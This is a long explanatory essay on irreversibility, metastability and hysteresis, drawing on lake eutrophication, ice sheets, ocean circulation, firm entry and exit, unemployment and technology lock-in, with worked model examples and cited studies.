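For the lake with *b* = 0.48 and no inflow, the height is V(x) = 0.24x² − x + arctan(x). This gives a barrier of 0.0079 between the murky valley and the hilltop, and *C* is about 47. If σ is 0.0397, the phosphorus typically strays about 6% from its resting level of 1.33, and the exponent is 10. The exponential factor is then about 22,000, and the mean wait is about a million units of time. Halving the noise reduces the typical variation to about 3% but raises the exponent to 40 and the factor to about 2 × 10¹⁷. If one unit of time is a year, the mean wait is then around 10¹⁹ years, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. The lake is still in a metastable state rather than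 an absorbing one.

The estimate assumes many small, independent disturbances, which can carry the ball uphill only if enough of them happen to push in the same direction. Meyer distinguishes resilience to such repeated disturbances, which depends on the valley's steepness, from resilience to a single large one, which depends on the distance to the hilltop. If a flood removed half the lake's phosphorus once every 200 years on average, the mean wait would be at most about 200 years, whatever the formula gave for ordinary weather.

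### Does a very long wait make the distinction pointless?

For someone who can only wait, a state that will probably outlast the Sun is no different in practice from one that will never end. A town beside a lake that will take about a million years to clear is no better off than if the lake would never clear, and it should not base its plans on recovery.

The distinction matters to people who can act, because they can shorten the wait when a change is only very hard to reverse, but have no comparable steps to take for a species that has vanished without trace. Raising *b* from 0.48 to 0.49 leaves the murky state in place but lowers the barrier to about a third of its height. With the stronger of the two noise levels, the exponent drops from 10 to about 3.5 and the mean wait from a million years to roughly 2,000, though the formula is less accurate for such a small exponent. Raising *b* to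 just above 0.50 removes the barrier altogether.

If a loss would be strictly irreversible, effort is useful only before it happens. If the loss could be reversed, it also makes sense to put some effort into keeping that possible, for instance by storing seeds and records, maintaining equipment or preserving the authority to use it. The same applies to an absorbing state that people can reverse from outside, since the animals on the island can be replaced only as long as someone protects the mainland population.

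A very long predicted wait is also less certain than it looks. In the lake example, misjudging the strength of the noise by a factor of two changes the exponential factor about 10¹³-fold. People seldom know it that precisely, and it may change over time. Anyone able to suppress the noise, perhaps with AI, could also prolong a metastable state enormously without making it absorbing.

### How economists and lawyers define irreversibility

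Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. The thermodynamic sense is of little use for choosing between policies. As Buhr and colleagues note, complete reversibility in that sense is unattainable in the real world, so a murky lake and an extinct species would both count as irreversible. They argue that "irreversible" in environmental research usually both describes and evaluates a change, because authors use the word mostly for changes they regard as bad.

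Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". On this view, reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it would cost to revoke, and whether something else could substitute for what was lost. The lake model easily accommodates the first two variables but leaves out substitution, since it has only one lake and no alternative source of clean water.

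Economists who study investment define an irreversible decision more narrowly, as one with sunk (unrecoverable) costs. Sunstein's examples include advertising and even buying office equipment, which resells for much less than it cost. By this standard, irreversibility is common and often trivial. It still matters because someone who makes such an investment gives up the chance to wait for better information.

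The value of keeping that chance is called option value, and it is the first of Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible environmental harm. Sunstein takes it from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to log a redwood forest. Suppose that logging would earn 10, and that the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 2 or 16, with equal probability. If the owner had to choose now between logging the forest and keeping it for good, logging would be better, because the forest's expected value is only 9. If the owner can wait at no cost until the forest's value is known, they will keep it when it is worth 16 and log it when it is worth 2. Waiting is then worth 13 on average, 3 more than logging at once.

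Option value does not always favour protecting the environment, because protection can also involve sunk costs. Sunstein notes that a country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions makes investments it cannot recover, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power may create new irreversible risks. Each choice then closes off some options, and people have to compare the likely losses.

Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility concerns what is lost. When people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, they partly mean that a species is unique and that neither money nor any other good is the same kind of thing. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable and stresses that this does not make them infinitely valuable. The conception therefore affects how people should think about a loss but does not determine how much they should pay to prevent it.

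Legal texts often mention irreversibility without defining it. The Rio Declaration of 1992, an international statement of environmental principles, calls for precaution against "serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, the "or" would include permanent but trivial changes. Sunstein objects that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too, and argues that the harm must also reach a certain magnitude. American courts apply a similar test when they consider a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity until the court decides the case. The plaintiff has to show that harm both serious and irreparable is likely.

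The US National Environmental Policy Act puts more weight on timing. It requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts have insisted that agencies prepare this analysis before making the commitments. In a later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) also counts a loss as irreparable when a remedy exists but is not enough, and perhaps when outsiders can never know whether it is enough. This is broader than strict irreversibility because it includes losses that someone could partly repair.

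The definitions conflict most over what counts as a return. Verbruggen lets people choose how much weight to give to the identity of what was lost and how much to its function. Pols and Romijn warn that a focus on function can miss what a community values. If a company cuts down a sacred grove and plants an equally large one elsewhere, the new trees may do everything the old ones did for the soil and the birds, but the community has still lost its grove. The same problem could arise at the lake with *b* = 0.48. Removing phosphorus might restore clear water and good fishing, which would reverse the change in function. But if a fish that lived only in that lake had died out during the murky years, its loss would still be strictly irreversible.

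## Do real ecosystems and the climate behave this way?

Lakes provide some of the best tests of the theory, because many towns cleaned up their sewage decades ago and biologists have sampled the water ever since.

### Two lakes polluted by sewage

Lake Washington, on the edge of Seattle, received treated sewage from the 1940s until engineers diverted the sewage to the sea between 1963 and 1968. Measurements led by the zoologist W. T. Edmondson show that phosphorus in the water fell from about 70 milligrams per cubic metre to about 16 by 1975, and the algae declined with it.

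Shagawa Lake, in northern Minnesota, received wastewater from the town of Ely for nearly 80 years. In *A Six-Year Water, Phosphorus, and Nitrogen Budget for Shagawa Lake, Minnesota*, Malueg, Larsen and colleagues (1975) calculated that the wastewater supplied about 80% of the lake's phosphorus but only 2% of its water between 1967 and 1972. In 1973 a new treatment plant cut the total inflow of phosphorus by 80%, so it must have caught nearly all of the town's share. Yet the lake recovered less than expected, according to *Analysis of Sediment Characteristics and Total Phosphorus Models for Shagawa Lake* (1999), even though its average phosphorus level of 30 to 60 milligrams per cubic metre had been lower than Lake Washington's peak. Summer algal blooms continued, and more than 20 years later the sediment still released enough phosphorus to significantly affect the level in the water.

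Later accounts suggest that Shagawa is recovering slowly rather than showing hysteresis. Meyers's *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, an entry in a database of thresholds, classes the lake as a "demonstrated" regime shift and notes that the lack of oxygen had not reversed by 1981, but eight years is too short to distinguish hysteresis from a slow recovery. Timberjay's *Testing offers mostly good news for White Iron chain*, a local newspaper report, describes the lake as still affected by the old discharge but continuing to improve. In the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's profile *On a passed-down boat, Shagawa Lake water monitoring spans generations*, a resident who remembers the green summers of the 1960s and 1970s can now see rocks and crayfish on the bottom. This is only one person's recollection, but if the lake could stay murky indefinitely at the lower inflow, it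 should not have cleared at all.

However, a lake may leave the murky state only after its sediment has lost enough phosphorus, as in the model with a changing sediment store. Such a lake would stay murky for years and then clear quickly, whereas a lake that is merely slow to recover would improve gradually. The reports of steady improvement fit slow recovery better. A full test would also need the inflow at which Shagawa first turned green, but nobody was measuring phosphorus then.

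Depth probably explains part of the difference between the two lakes. Lake Washington is about 33 metres deep on average and Shagawa about 6, and Lake Washington's bottom water kept its oxygen, which helps sediment hold phosphorus. Shagawa's pollution had also lasted much longer. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, describes experiments on whole lakes in Ontario that show how quickly a lake can recover after a short period of pollution. Researchers added phosphorus to Lake 304 for two years, stopped for two years while still adding nitrogen, then added phosphorus for another two. The algae multiplied during both periods of phosphorus addition and declined rapidly after each. Two years may have been too short to build up a large store of phosphorus in the sediment.

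### How long do lakes take to recover?

Schindler also cites a review of 35 lakes in which people had reduced the inflow of phosphorus. Phosphorus and algae usually declined, and most lakes settled into a new steady state within 10 to 15 years. Phosphorus from the sediment seems to have been the main cause of the delay. The rate of decline did not depend on how quickly water passed through a lake.

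These results are encouraging, but the new steady state may differ from the old one. In Little Mere, a shallow English lake, algae had not declined detectably after 12 years. In Lake Arresø in Denmark, algae did decline, but the blooms remained too dense for underwater plants to grow back. Someone who measured only phosphorus might call such a lake recovered even though its plants and fish had not returned.

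Much of what limnologists (scientists who study lakes) call hysteresis is a delay in the lake's response, so reports of "hysteresis" in lakes can't be counted as evidence of a gap between two thresholds. For example, Schindler says that Lake Washington showed "strong hysteresis" because its algae took several years to decline, but they declined in proportion to the phosphorus, as one would expect in a lake with a single stable state.

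Delays in recovery can be very long. Hinterthuer's *Researchers Identify Five "Phases of Recovery" for a Nutrient Polluted Lake* describes a computer model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin that researchers built using four decades of data. After a drastic cut in phosphorus, the simulated water became noticeably clearer almost at once, but heavy algal growth and oxygen-starved bottom water persisted for decades, and in some cases for more than a century, before the improvement accelerated. Anyone judging such a lake after 30 years would wrongly conclude that it was trapped in its polluted state.

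### Lake Veluwe: different thresholds on the way up and down

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which is 1.5 metres deep on average, provides better evidence of hysteresis because researchers could follow both the decline and the recovery of its plants. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of data in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (2007). The lever is the phosphorus in the water, and the state is the share of the lake covered by stoneworts, which are algae that grow like underwater plants.

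In 1969, stoneworts still covered a considerable part of the lake, although phosphorus had already passed 0.20 milligrams per litre. They then vanished and did not start to return until about 1990, when phosphorus was below 0.10. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis*, fitted a curve to these data and estimated that the plants disappeared at a tipping threshold of 0.23 and could return only at a threshold of 0.07, which is 70% lower.

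The recovery did not follow the lake equation. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus inflow by about two thirds and began flushing the lake with cleaner water in winter. Phosphorus and algae soon dropped to about a quarter of their peak, so phosphorus release from the sediment was not the main obstacle. The water stayed murky because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up loose sediment that no plants were left to hold down.

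A run of cold winters in the mid-1980s helped end the dominance of a cyanobacterium that thrives in murky water. Stoneworts then recolonised the shallowest areas, and for several years the water was clear above the plants but murky in the deeper parts. Between 1993 and 1998, commercial fishing reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The plants spread, zebra mussels returned and filtered the water, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear.

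Several observations support the idea that the lake has alternative stable states. The boundary between clear and murky water was sharp, and the clear patches recovered quickly after a storm. In 2002, dredging and record rainfall clouded the lake, but it cleared again the following year, as expected if the disturbance was too weak to push it into the murky state.

Other details weaken the case. Ibelings and colleagues had to estimate the plant cover before 1969 from counts of the birds that ate the plants. Nitrogen also fell along with phosphorus, from more than 6 milligrams per litre in 1977 to below about 1.2 in 1996 and 1997, when the stoneworts spread fastest. Fishing helped too, so we can't tell from the record how far phosphorus alone would have had to fall to clear the whole lake. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data cannot formally establish cause and effect.

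A well-fitting curve is not conclusive evidence either. The model of Hao and colleagues can reproduce a loop between two thresholds, but a slow response can also produce a loop. They apply it to a grassland that received nitrogen for 10 years and then none for 20, and conclude that ending the nitrogen will not by itself restore the plant diversity. They write that recovery will require "an extended period or additional restoration measures", but if an extended period would be enough, the grassland may only be slow to recover.

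### What would prove that alternative stable states exist?

In *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (2003), Scheffer and Carpenter list three patterns in field data that hint at alternative stable states. The first is a sudden jump over time. For example, dust in ocean sediment off Africa suggests that the Sahara's vegetation collapsed between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago after declining gradually for millennia. The second is a set of similar sites that fall into two distinct groups, such as ditches that are either covered with floating plants or nearly free of them. The third is a relationship between state and lever that is better described by two separate lines than by one.

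None of these is conclusive, since an unnoticed jump in some outside condition or a steep but reversible response could produce all three.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence, though each kind has its own weakness:

| Experiment | Example | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Start from different states under the same conditions | In tanks with a floating and a submerged plant, the outcome depended on how much of each was there at the start | Outside the laboratory, an unnoticed difference between sites |
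| Disturb the system once and see whether the change lasts | Temporary removal of fish turned murky lakes clear | A slow return: Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for six years, then began to turn murky |
| Raise the lever slowly, then lower it | Stoneworts in Lake Veluwe | The lever moved too fast for the system to keep up |

The new state must also outlast the organisms that were there when it began. Barnacles that keep other species off a rock for as long as they live form a stable state only if young barnacles replace them.

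Schröder, Persson and de Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, applied criteria of this kind to 35 published experiments. They judged 14 unsuitable as tests. Thirteen of the other 21 showed alternative stable states, and eight showed their absence. So alternative stable states do occur, at least under experimental conditions. But 13 out of 21 doesn't estimate how common they are in nature, because researchers are more likely to run such experiments where they expect to find them.

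Proving that a system has only one stable state is harder still, because one would have to show that it ends up in the same condition from every possible starting point. Scheffer and Carpenter therefore ask who should bear the burden of proof, and warn that wrongly assuming a single state could lead people to believe they can easily reverse pollution. This is reasonable advice about risk, but it doesn't make alternative states more probable in any given lake.

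### An experiment with microbes in jars

In theory, stronger positive feedback should make hysteresis more likely. In *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*, Garnier, Hulot and Petchey (2020) tested this by varying the feedback directly, which they believed nobody had done before.

Garnier and colleagues began with simulations of a general ecosystem model. It has the same form as the lake equation, with a loss rate of 1 and an adjustable exponent that sets the strength of the feedback. The curve folds only if the exponent is above about 3.7. They moved the lever up and back down in either 200 or 20,000 steps to account for delays.

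The living version used 250-millilitre jars, each holding 100 millilitres of nutrient solution. Every jar contained two species of bacteria, two single-celled species that ate the bacteria, and a single-celled predator that ate those two species. All five used oxygen. In open jars, oxygen from the air replaced what the organisms consumed, so their activity had little effect on their surroundings. Sealed jars had no outside supply, so the feedback between the organisms and the oxygen was strong. Jars in three intermediate treatments received regular injections of 200, 100 or 50 millilitres of air.

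The researchers then warmed all the jars from 15 to 25 °C over 30 days, held them at 25 °C for a week, and cooled them back to 15 °C over another 30 days. They measured hysteresis as the average difference between the state during warming and the state at the same temperature during cooling.

Jars with stronger feedback showed more hysteresis and a more curved response, as the theory predicts. But there was no sign that stronger feedback increased the number of distinct states, the prediction that matters most for irreversibility. Garnier and colleagues used only one speed of temperature change, and sealing a jar also slows the replacement of oxygen, so some or all of the extra hysteresis could be a delay in the response. No jars stayed at 15 °C throughout, so changes that would have happened anyway over the 67 days may have contributed to the loops. Repeating the experiment with much slower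 temperature changes would help show how much of the hysteresis was a delay.

Garnier and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which yeast did show alternative stable states. Yeast cells break down sugar outside their bodies and share the product, so a dense population can grow where a sparse one starves. When researchers diluted the cultures heavily every day, populations that started above a certain density survived and those that started below it died out. Because the conditions were the same for both, a delay can't easily explain the result.

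### How common are thresholds in nature?

If thresholds were widespread, they should show up in large collections of data. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020), Hillebrand and colleagues looked for them in 36 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities, and rarely found any. As the pressure on a community increased, the effects mostly became larger and more variable rather than jumping at a particular level.

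Hillebrand and colleagues also simulated data that did contain thresholds, and found that a small amount of random variation could hide them. Their result therefore can't show that thresholds are rare, but it does show that people should not expect to find one in ordinary field data. Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that environmental policy should stop relying on thresholds. The study looked at what happens as pressure rises, so it provides little evidence about whether a system would return along the same path if the pressure fell.

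Shallow lakes are the ecosystem for which the theory is best known. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns in shallow lake chlorophyll-a* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) compared chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae, in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States with chlorophyll in simulated lakes with and without alternative stable states. If many lakes had two stable states, those with similar nutrient levels should fall into a clear group and a murky group, and averaging over several years should make the groups easier to see. Davidson and colleagues found no such groups, and chlorophyll instead tended to rise with nutrients.

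This is strong evidence against the idea that most shallow lakes have two widely separated states, but weaker evidence against hysteresis in particular lakes. Scheffer and Carpenter had warned that tests for separate groups often miss them when data are limited. Lakes with different depths and sediments also tip at different nutrient levels, which blurs the groups when researchers pool the lakes' data. Chlorophyll may also be the wrong thing to measure. In Lake Veluwe it fell promptly after 1979, but the water stayed murky and the plants did not return for about another decade. Still, the murky state in the theory is usually dominated by algae, so the theory's defenders can't dismiss data on algae altogether.

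Some of the hysteresis in computer models of lakes may come from the models' simplifications. PCLake, a widely used model, gives a lake one uniform depth, so once enough light reaches the bottom, plants can grow everywhere at once. In a real lake, they can start in the shallows and spread. In *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model*, Andersen, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) modelled Lake Hinge, a small Danish lake, as 16 layers of water, each with its own patch of sediment. They adjusted the model to match measurements from the lake, then ran it for 60 years at each of 75 levels of phosphorus inflow, once starting with murky water and once with clear water.

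The response was more gradual than in earlier work with the box model, but some hysteresis remained. At phosphorus inflows between about 7 and 10 milligrams per square metre of lake per day, the outcome depended on the starting state, and the lake's actual inflow was within this range. At that inflow, plants covered about 12% of the bed if the simulated lake started clear, whereas the real, murky lake had at most a few per cent. To start moving a murky lake towards the clear state, people would have to cut the inflow by 16 to 20%.

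Even this moderate gap may be partly a delay. Andersen and colleagues report that phosphorus in the sediment had often not settled by the end of the 60 years, and that with a 20% cut in inflow the plants showed no apparent change for the first 40 years. The model also poorly reproduced year-to-year changes in plant cover, which is central to the theory. The study shows that assuming a uniform depth can exaggerate how abruptly a lake changes, but not that the hysteresis is an artefact.

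This evidence suggests that gradual responses are common and that hysteresis occurs in some systems, often with a smaller gap between the tipping and return thresholds than the classic diagrams imply. A claim that a particular ecosystem has a distant return threshold needs evidence from that ecosystem or a very similar one.

### The Greenland ice sheet

Estimates of hysteresis in the climate come mainly from models, because nobody can warm and cool the Earth to see whether it returns to its earlier state. In the main feedback for the Greenland ice sheet, melting lowers the ice surface to altitudes where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. The same effect hinders regrowth, because snow that falls on low, bare ground melts more easily than snow that falls on top of ice kilometres thick.

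Estimates of the Greenland ice sheet's tipping threshold differ considerably. Bochow and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, used two ice-sheet models and put it at 1.7 to 2.3 °C of global warming above pre-industrial levels. Petrini and colleagues (2025), in *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt*, obtained about 3.4 °C with a different model. In their simulations, the ice sheet's survival depends largely on whether its western edge stays in contact with high ground near the coast. Once the edge retreats from there, the rest of the ice sheet melts over many thousands of years.

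Gregory, George and Smith (2020), in *Large and irreversible future decline of the Greenland ice sheet*, found no sharp threshold for warming; the warmer they made the climate, the smaller the ice sheet that remained. But they did find hysteresis. The ice sheet now holds enough water to raise the sea by about 7 metres. If it shrank to less than about 4 metres' worth, restoring the climate of the late 20th century would not bring all of it back, because less snow would fall in the north once the ice there had gone. The sea would stay about 2 metres higher. There might therefore be no sudden change to alert people when the loss became hard to reverse.

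The three studies all find that a large loss would be very hard to undo, but they differ on how much warming would cause it. Hysteresis may matter little to people planning over centuries, because even an ice sheet that could regrow completely would need thousands of years to do so. It matters more to later generations, who would have to make the climate colder than it was before, instead of only restoring it and waiting.

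### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. Fresh water from rain or melting ice makes the surface water lighter and so weakens the sinking. A weaker circulation brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further.

In *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-Of-The-Art Global Climate Model*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2023) measured the resulting hysteresis in a full global climate model. (AMOC is the usual abbreviation for the circulation.) They slowly increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic for 2,200 simulated years, then reduced it at the same rate for another 2,200. The circulation collapsed as the flow increased and recovered as it decreased. The two thresholds were about 0.4 million cubic metres per second apart, which is more than 40 times the rate at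 which Greenland has been losing ice in recent decades. Once the recovery began, it was about six times faster than the collapse.

Other models differ on whether the circulation would recover. *Understanding AMOC stability* (Jackson et al., 2023) describes what happened when extra fresh water was added to eight climate models for a limited time. The circulation weakened in all eight. After the extra water stopped, it recovered in half of them and stayed weak in the other half. It failed to recover in the runs where it had become weakest, as expected if a push had carried the state over a hilltop. But these simulations need a lot of computing time and cover a limited period, so a very slow recovery could be mistaken for none.

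Studies published in 2025 also differ on what would count as a collapse. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker and colleagues analysed 34 models under extreme greenhouse gas levels or large inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and some of it had to sink again in the Atlantic. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued beyond 2100. With high emissions, the circulation in every model became weak and shallow, with no deep sinking in the northern Atlantic. The heat carried northwards at 26°N, roughly the latitude of Miami, fell to 20–40% of its present value.

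These findings are compatible, because some water can keep circulating after the part that warms northern Europe has largely shut down. Neither study was designed to find how far greenhouse gases would have to fall before the circulation recovered. The gap of 0.4 million cubic metres per second applies to fresh water in a single model, and nobody can yet translate it into a reliable return threshold for global warming.

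## Why do firms and economies not return when the cause is gone?

In lakes and ice sheets, feedback holds the system in its new state. Economists have shown that hysteresis can also arise without feedback, when switching between two states costs money and the future is uncertain.

### When to enter a market and when to leave

Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that can make one unit of a product per year. To enter the market, the firm must spend an amount *k*, for example on a factory, that it can never recover. Production then costs *w* a year, and leaving the market costs *l*. The state is whether the firm is in the market, and the lever is the price of the product, which the firm cannot influence.

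If the firm expects the price never to change, its two thresholds are simple, with ρ as the interest rate:

- enter when the price is above w + ρk
- leave when the price is below w − ρl

A firm enters when the price rises above its full cost of production, which is the running cost plus interest on the entry cost. If closing costs money, the firm stays until the price falls some way below the running cost, because it will accept a small yearly loss to avoid paying for closure. In Dixit's base case, the running cost (*w*) is 1, the entry cost (*k*) is 4, the closure cost (*l*) is 0 and interest is 2.5% a year, so the firm enters above 1.10 and leaves below 1.00.

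Dixit then lets the price move up and down at random, typically by 10% a year, with no trend. The firm now enters only when the price reaches 1.47, a third above full cost, and leaves only when it falls to 0.77, almost a quarter below running cost. The hysteresis gap is seven times as wide as before.

At a price of 1.2, the firm does better to wait, even though entering would be profitable on average. In Dixit's equations, entering is worth 9.5 after the entry cost, and waiting is worth 10.6. Waiting is worth more because the firm can see whether the price falls and, if it does, avoid spending the 4 it costs to enter. The owner of the redwood forest did better to delay logging for the same reason. Entering and waiting are worth the same at a price of 1.47, which is the tipping threshold.

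The same reasoning delays a firm's exit. At a price of 0.9, a firm in the market loses 0.1 a year, yet staying is worth 5.3 and leaving only 4.7, because a firm that leaves must pay 4 again to return if the price recovers. Closing the factory is free in the base case, so the firm is reluctant to leave only because of the cost of coming back.

Solving the equations for other values shows how the gap depends on uncertainty and on the entry cost:

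| Entry cost *k* | Typical yearly price change | Enter at | Leave at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Cutting the entry cost by 99% shrinks the gap by only about 80%, so even a small unrecoverable cost can produce noticeable hysteresis. The model assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit, so the gap isn't due to risk aversion.

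In a later article, *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit observes that real firms wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before they invest, and then stay in business through long periods of losses. Economists had found this behavior puzzling, and Dixit thought the model explained it. The behavior does fit the model, but managers who are overconfident or slow to admit failure might also keep a loss-making factory open.

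### How a strong dollar could change trade for good

In this model, a temporary change in the price can have a lasting effect. If the price rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and then returns to 1.2, a firm that was outside the market enters and stays. The firm would leave only if the price fell to 0.77, which is 36% below the starting price.

Something similar may have happened when the dollar rose sharply between 1980 and 1985. Foreign goods became cheap for Americans, and American firms lost markets to foreign competitors. Many businesspeople doubted that the firms would recover these markets once the dollar fell, although conventional economics predicted that they would after some delay. *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) showed that the losses could last.

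In their model, a foreign firm pays *N* to enter the American market, for advertising, distribution and so on, and a smaller amount *M* in each later period to stay. Its operating profit *Y* rises with the value of the dollar, *E*. A firm that has just entered has the same prospects as one that has been there for years, so the decisions to enter and to stay differ only in their immediate cost. The two thresholds must therefore satisfy

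Y(E at entry) − Y(E at exit) = N − M

Since *N* is larger than *M*, the dollar has to fall below the level that brought the firm in before the firm will leave. Baldwin and Krugman stress that imports would remain higher even if the dollar returned to its old level and stayed there for ever.

Baldwin and Krugman found that the effect can persist in a whole economy, even though one might expect that, among thousands of industries, some firm would always be about to enter or leave. If industries differ mainly in how competitive foreign firms are, there is still a range of exchange rates within which no firm does either. Small fluctuations then have no lasting effect, but a large one shifts the whole relationship between the dollar and imports. Because a country must eventually pay for its imports, the dollar ends up below its original level. In their model, the lower dollar is enough to balance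 trade but not to win back the lost markets.

The paper contains no test against data, and it treats the exchange rate in each period as independent of the last, an assumption it acknowledges is unrealistic. A rough test soon became possible because the dollar fell back to about its late-1970s level, adjusted for inflation, as Krugman (1988) noted in *Long-Run Effects of the Strong Dollar*, so the original cause had gone. Campbell (2020) compared American manufacturing sectors that were more and less exposed to foreign trade, and also looked at Canada, whose currency rose just as sharply in the mid-2000s. He found that temporary shocks to relative prices had a "surprisingly persistent impact". The comparison between sectors helps to rule out causes that affected all of manufacturing, but a persistent effect doesn't show how far the currency would have to fall to reverse it.

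### European unemployment

Unemployment in Western Europe was negligible in the 1960s, rose after the oil shocks of the 1970s and kept rising in the 1980s. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) argued that past unemployment was keeping unemployment high.

Their preferred explanation distinguishes insiders, who have jobs and bargain over wages, from outsiders, who want jobs but have no say. Suppose that a firm employs 100 people and a recession costs 10 of them their jobs. When demand recovers, the remaining 90 can push for higher wages instead of letting the firm rehire the other 10. In the extreme case, any level of employment sustains itself:

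employment this year = employment last year + this year's surprise

This is an unusual kind of hysteresis. In the ball-and-valleys picture, the ball is on a flat plain. It stays wherever the last push left it, but an equal push in the opposite direction brings it back, so there is no gap between the tipping and return thresholds. Blanchard and Summers therefore concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by stimulating demand, whatever had caused it, as long as wage-setters did not expect the stimulus. If insiders expected it, they would raise their wage demands first.

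"Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem" also uses "hysteresis" loosely, for any very strong dependence on the past. In a century of British data, about 93% of any departure from average unemployment remained a year later. At that rate, half of a rise in unemployment would be gone after ten years. The stricter definition requires a permanent effect, so it would class this as a slow recovery rather than hysteresis.

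Blanchard and Summers's main evidence that persistent high unemployment could end was the American Depression. Unemployment was still 17.2% in 1939, ten years after the crash, and New York's mayor, Fiorello LaGuardia, had concluded that mass unemployment was the new norm. After rearmament and war, the rate was down to 1.2% by 1944. The economy recovered even though its stock of buildings and machinery had shrunk during the 1930s, so Blanchard and Summers doubted that a lack of capital was holding Europe back. American unions had probably mattered little in the Depression too, so the two economists suspected that hard times could set off the insider mechanism even where unions were weak, though they admitted that they had no fully satisfactory theory of how.

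European unemployment did eventually fall, though unevenly. The table combines their figures with those in Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026):

| Unemployment rate | 1961–1970 | 1985 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (West Germany before 1990) | 0.8% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| France | 0.9% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| United States | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.1% |

France's unemployment rate is still far above its 1960s level, but so much else has changed in 60 years that the oil shocks can hardly explain the whole difference. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023), a survey of the research, concludes that the rise in European unemployment was highly persistent but not permanent.

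Recessions with a known cause allow a cleaner test. Blanchard (2017, *Should We Get Rid of the Natural Rate Hypothesis?*) examined 22 recessions that governments and central banks had deliberately caused to reduce inflation. Several years after these recessions ended, unemployment was on average 1 to 3 percentage points higher than before they began, depending on the years compared. It had risen in 15 to 19 of the 22 cases. But most of these recessions happened in the early 1980s, so something else about that period may have contributed. The evidence for a lasting loss of output was also much weaker. Blanchard calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

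Recent American data support the same conclusion. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, a statistical study of demand shocks, finds that some of them permanently reduce employment, mainly because people stay unemployed for a long time or stop looking for work. The least productive workers suffer most. But no data series is long enough to distinguish a permanent loss from one that fades over many decades, and Cerra and colleagues describe a long dispute over this problem in data on national output. They also cite evidence that a booming labour market can undo some of the damage.

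### Technologies that win because they are ahead

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. This is a form of feedback, so the picture of stable states as valleys separated by hills applies again.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur imagines buyers who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a buyer's own preference is worth 10 and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its value. While the two are nearly level, all buyers follow their own preference and the lead changes at random. Once A happens to be 11 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so the market has reached an absorbing state in which B never sells again.

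Outsiders could still reverse it with a subsidy, but the amount needed rises with every sale. When A leads by 11, just over 1 per buyer would win back those who prefer B, but it would take more than 90 per buyer when A leads by 100.

The winner may also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, the first buyer would get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, so everyone starts with A. After 100 sales, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it instead.

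The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched, although in US Navy experiments that David cites, the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

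Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed and noted that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists switching to the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a matched group that trained on QWERTY.

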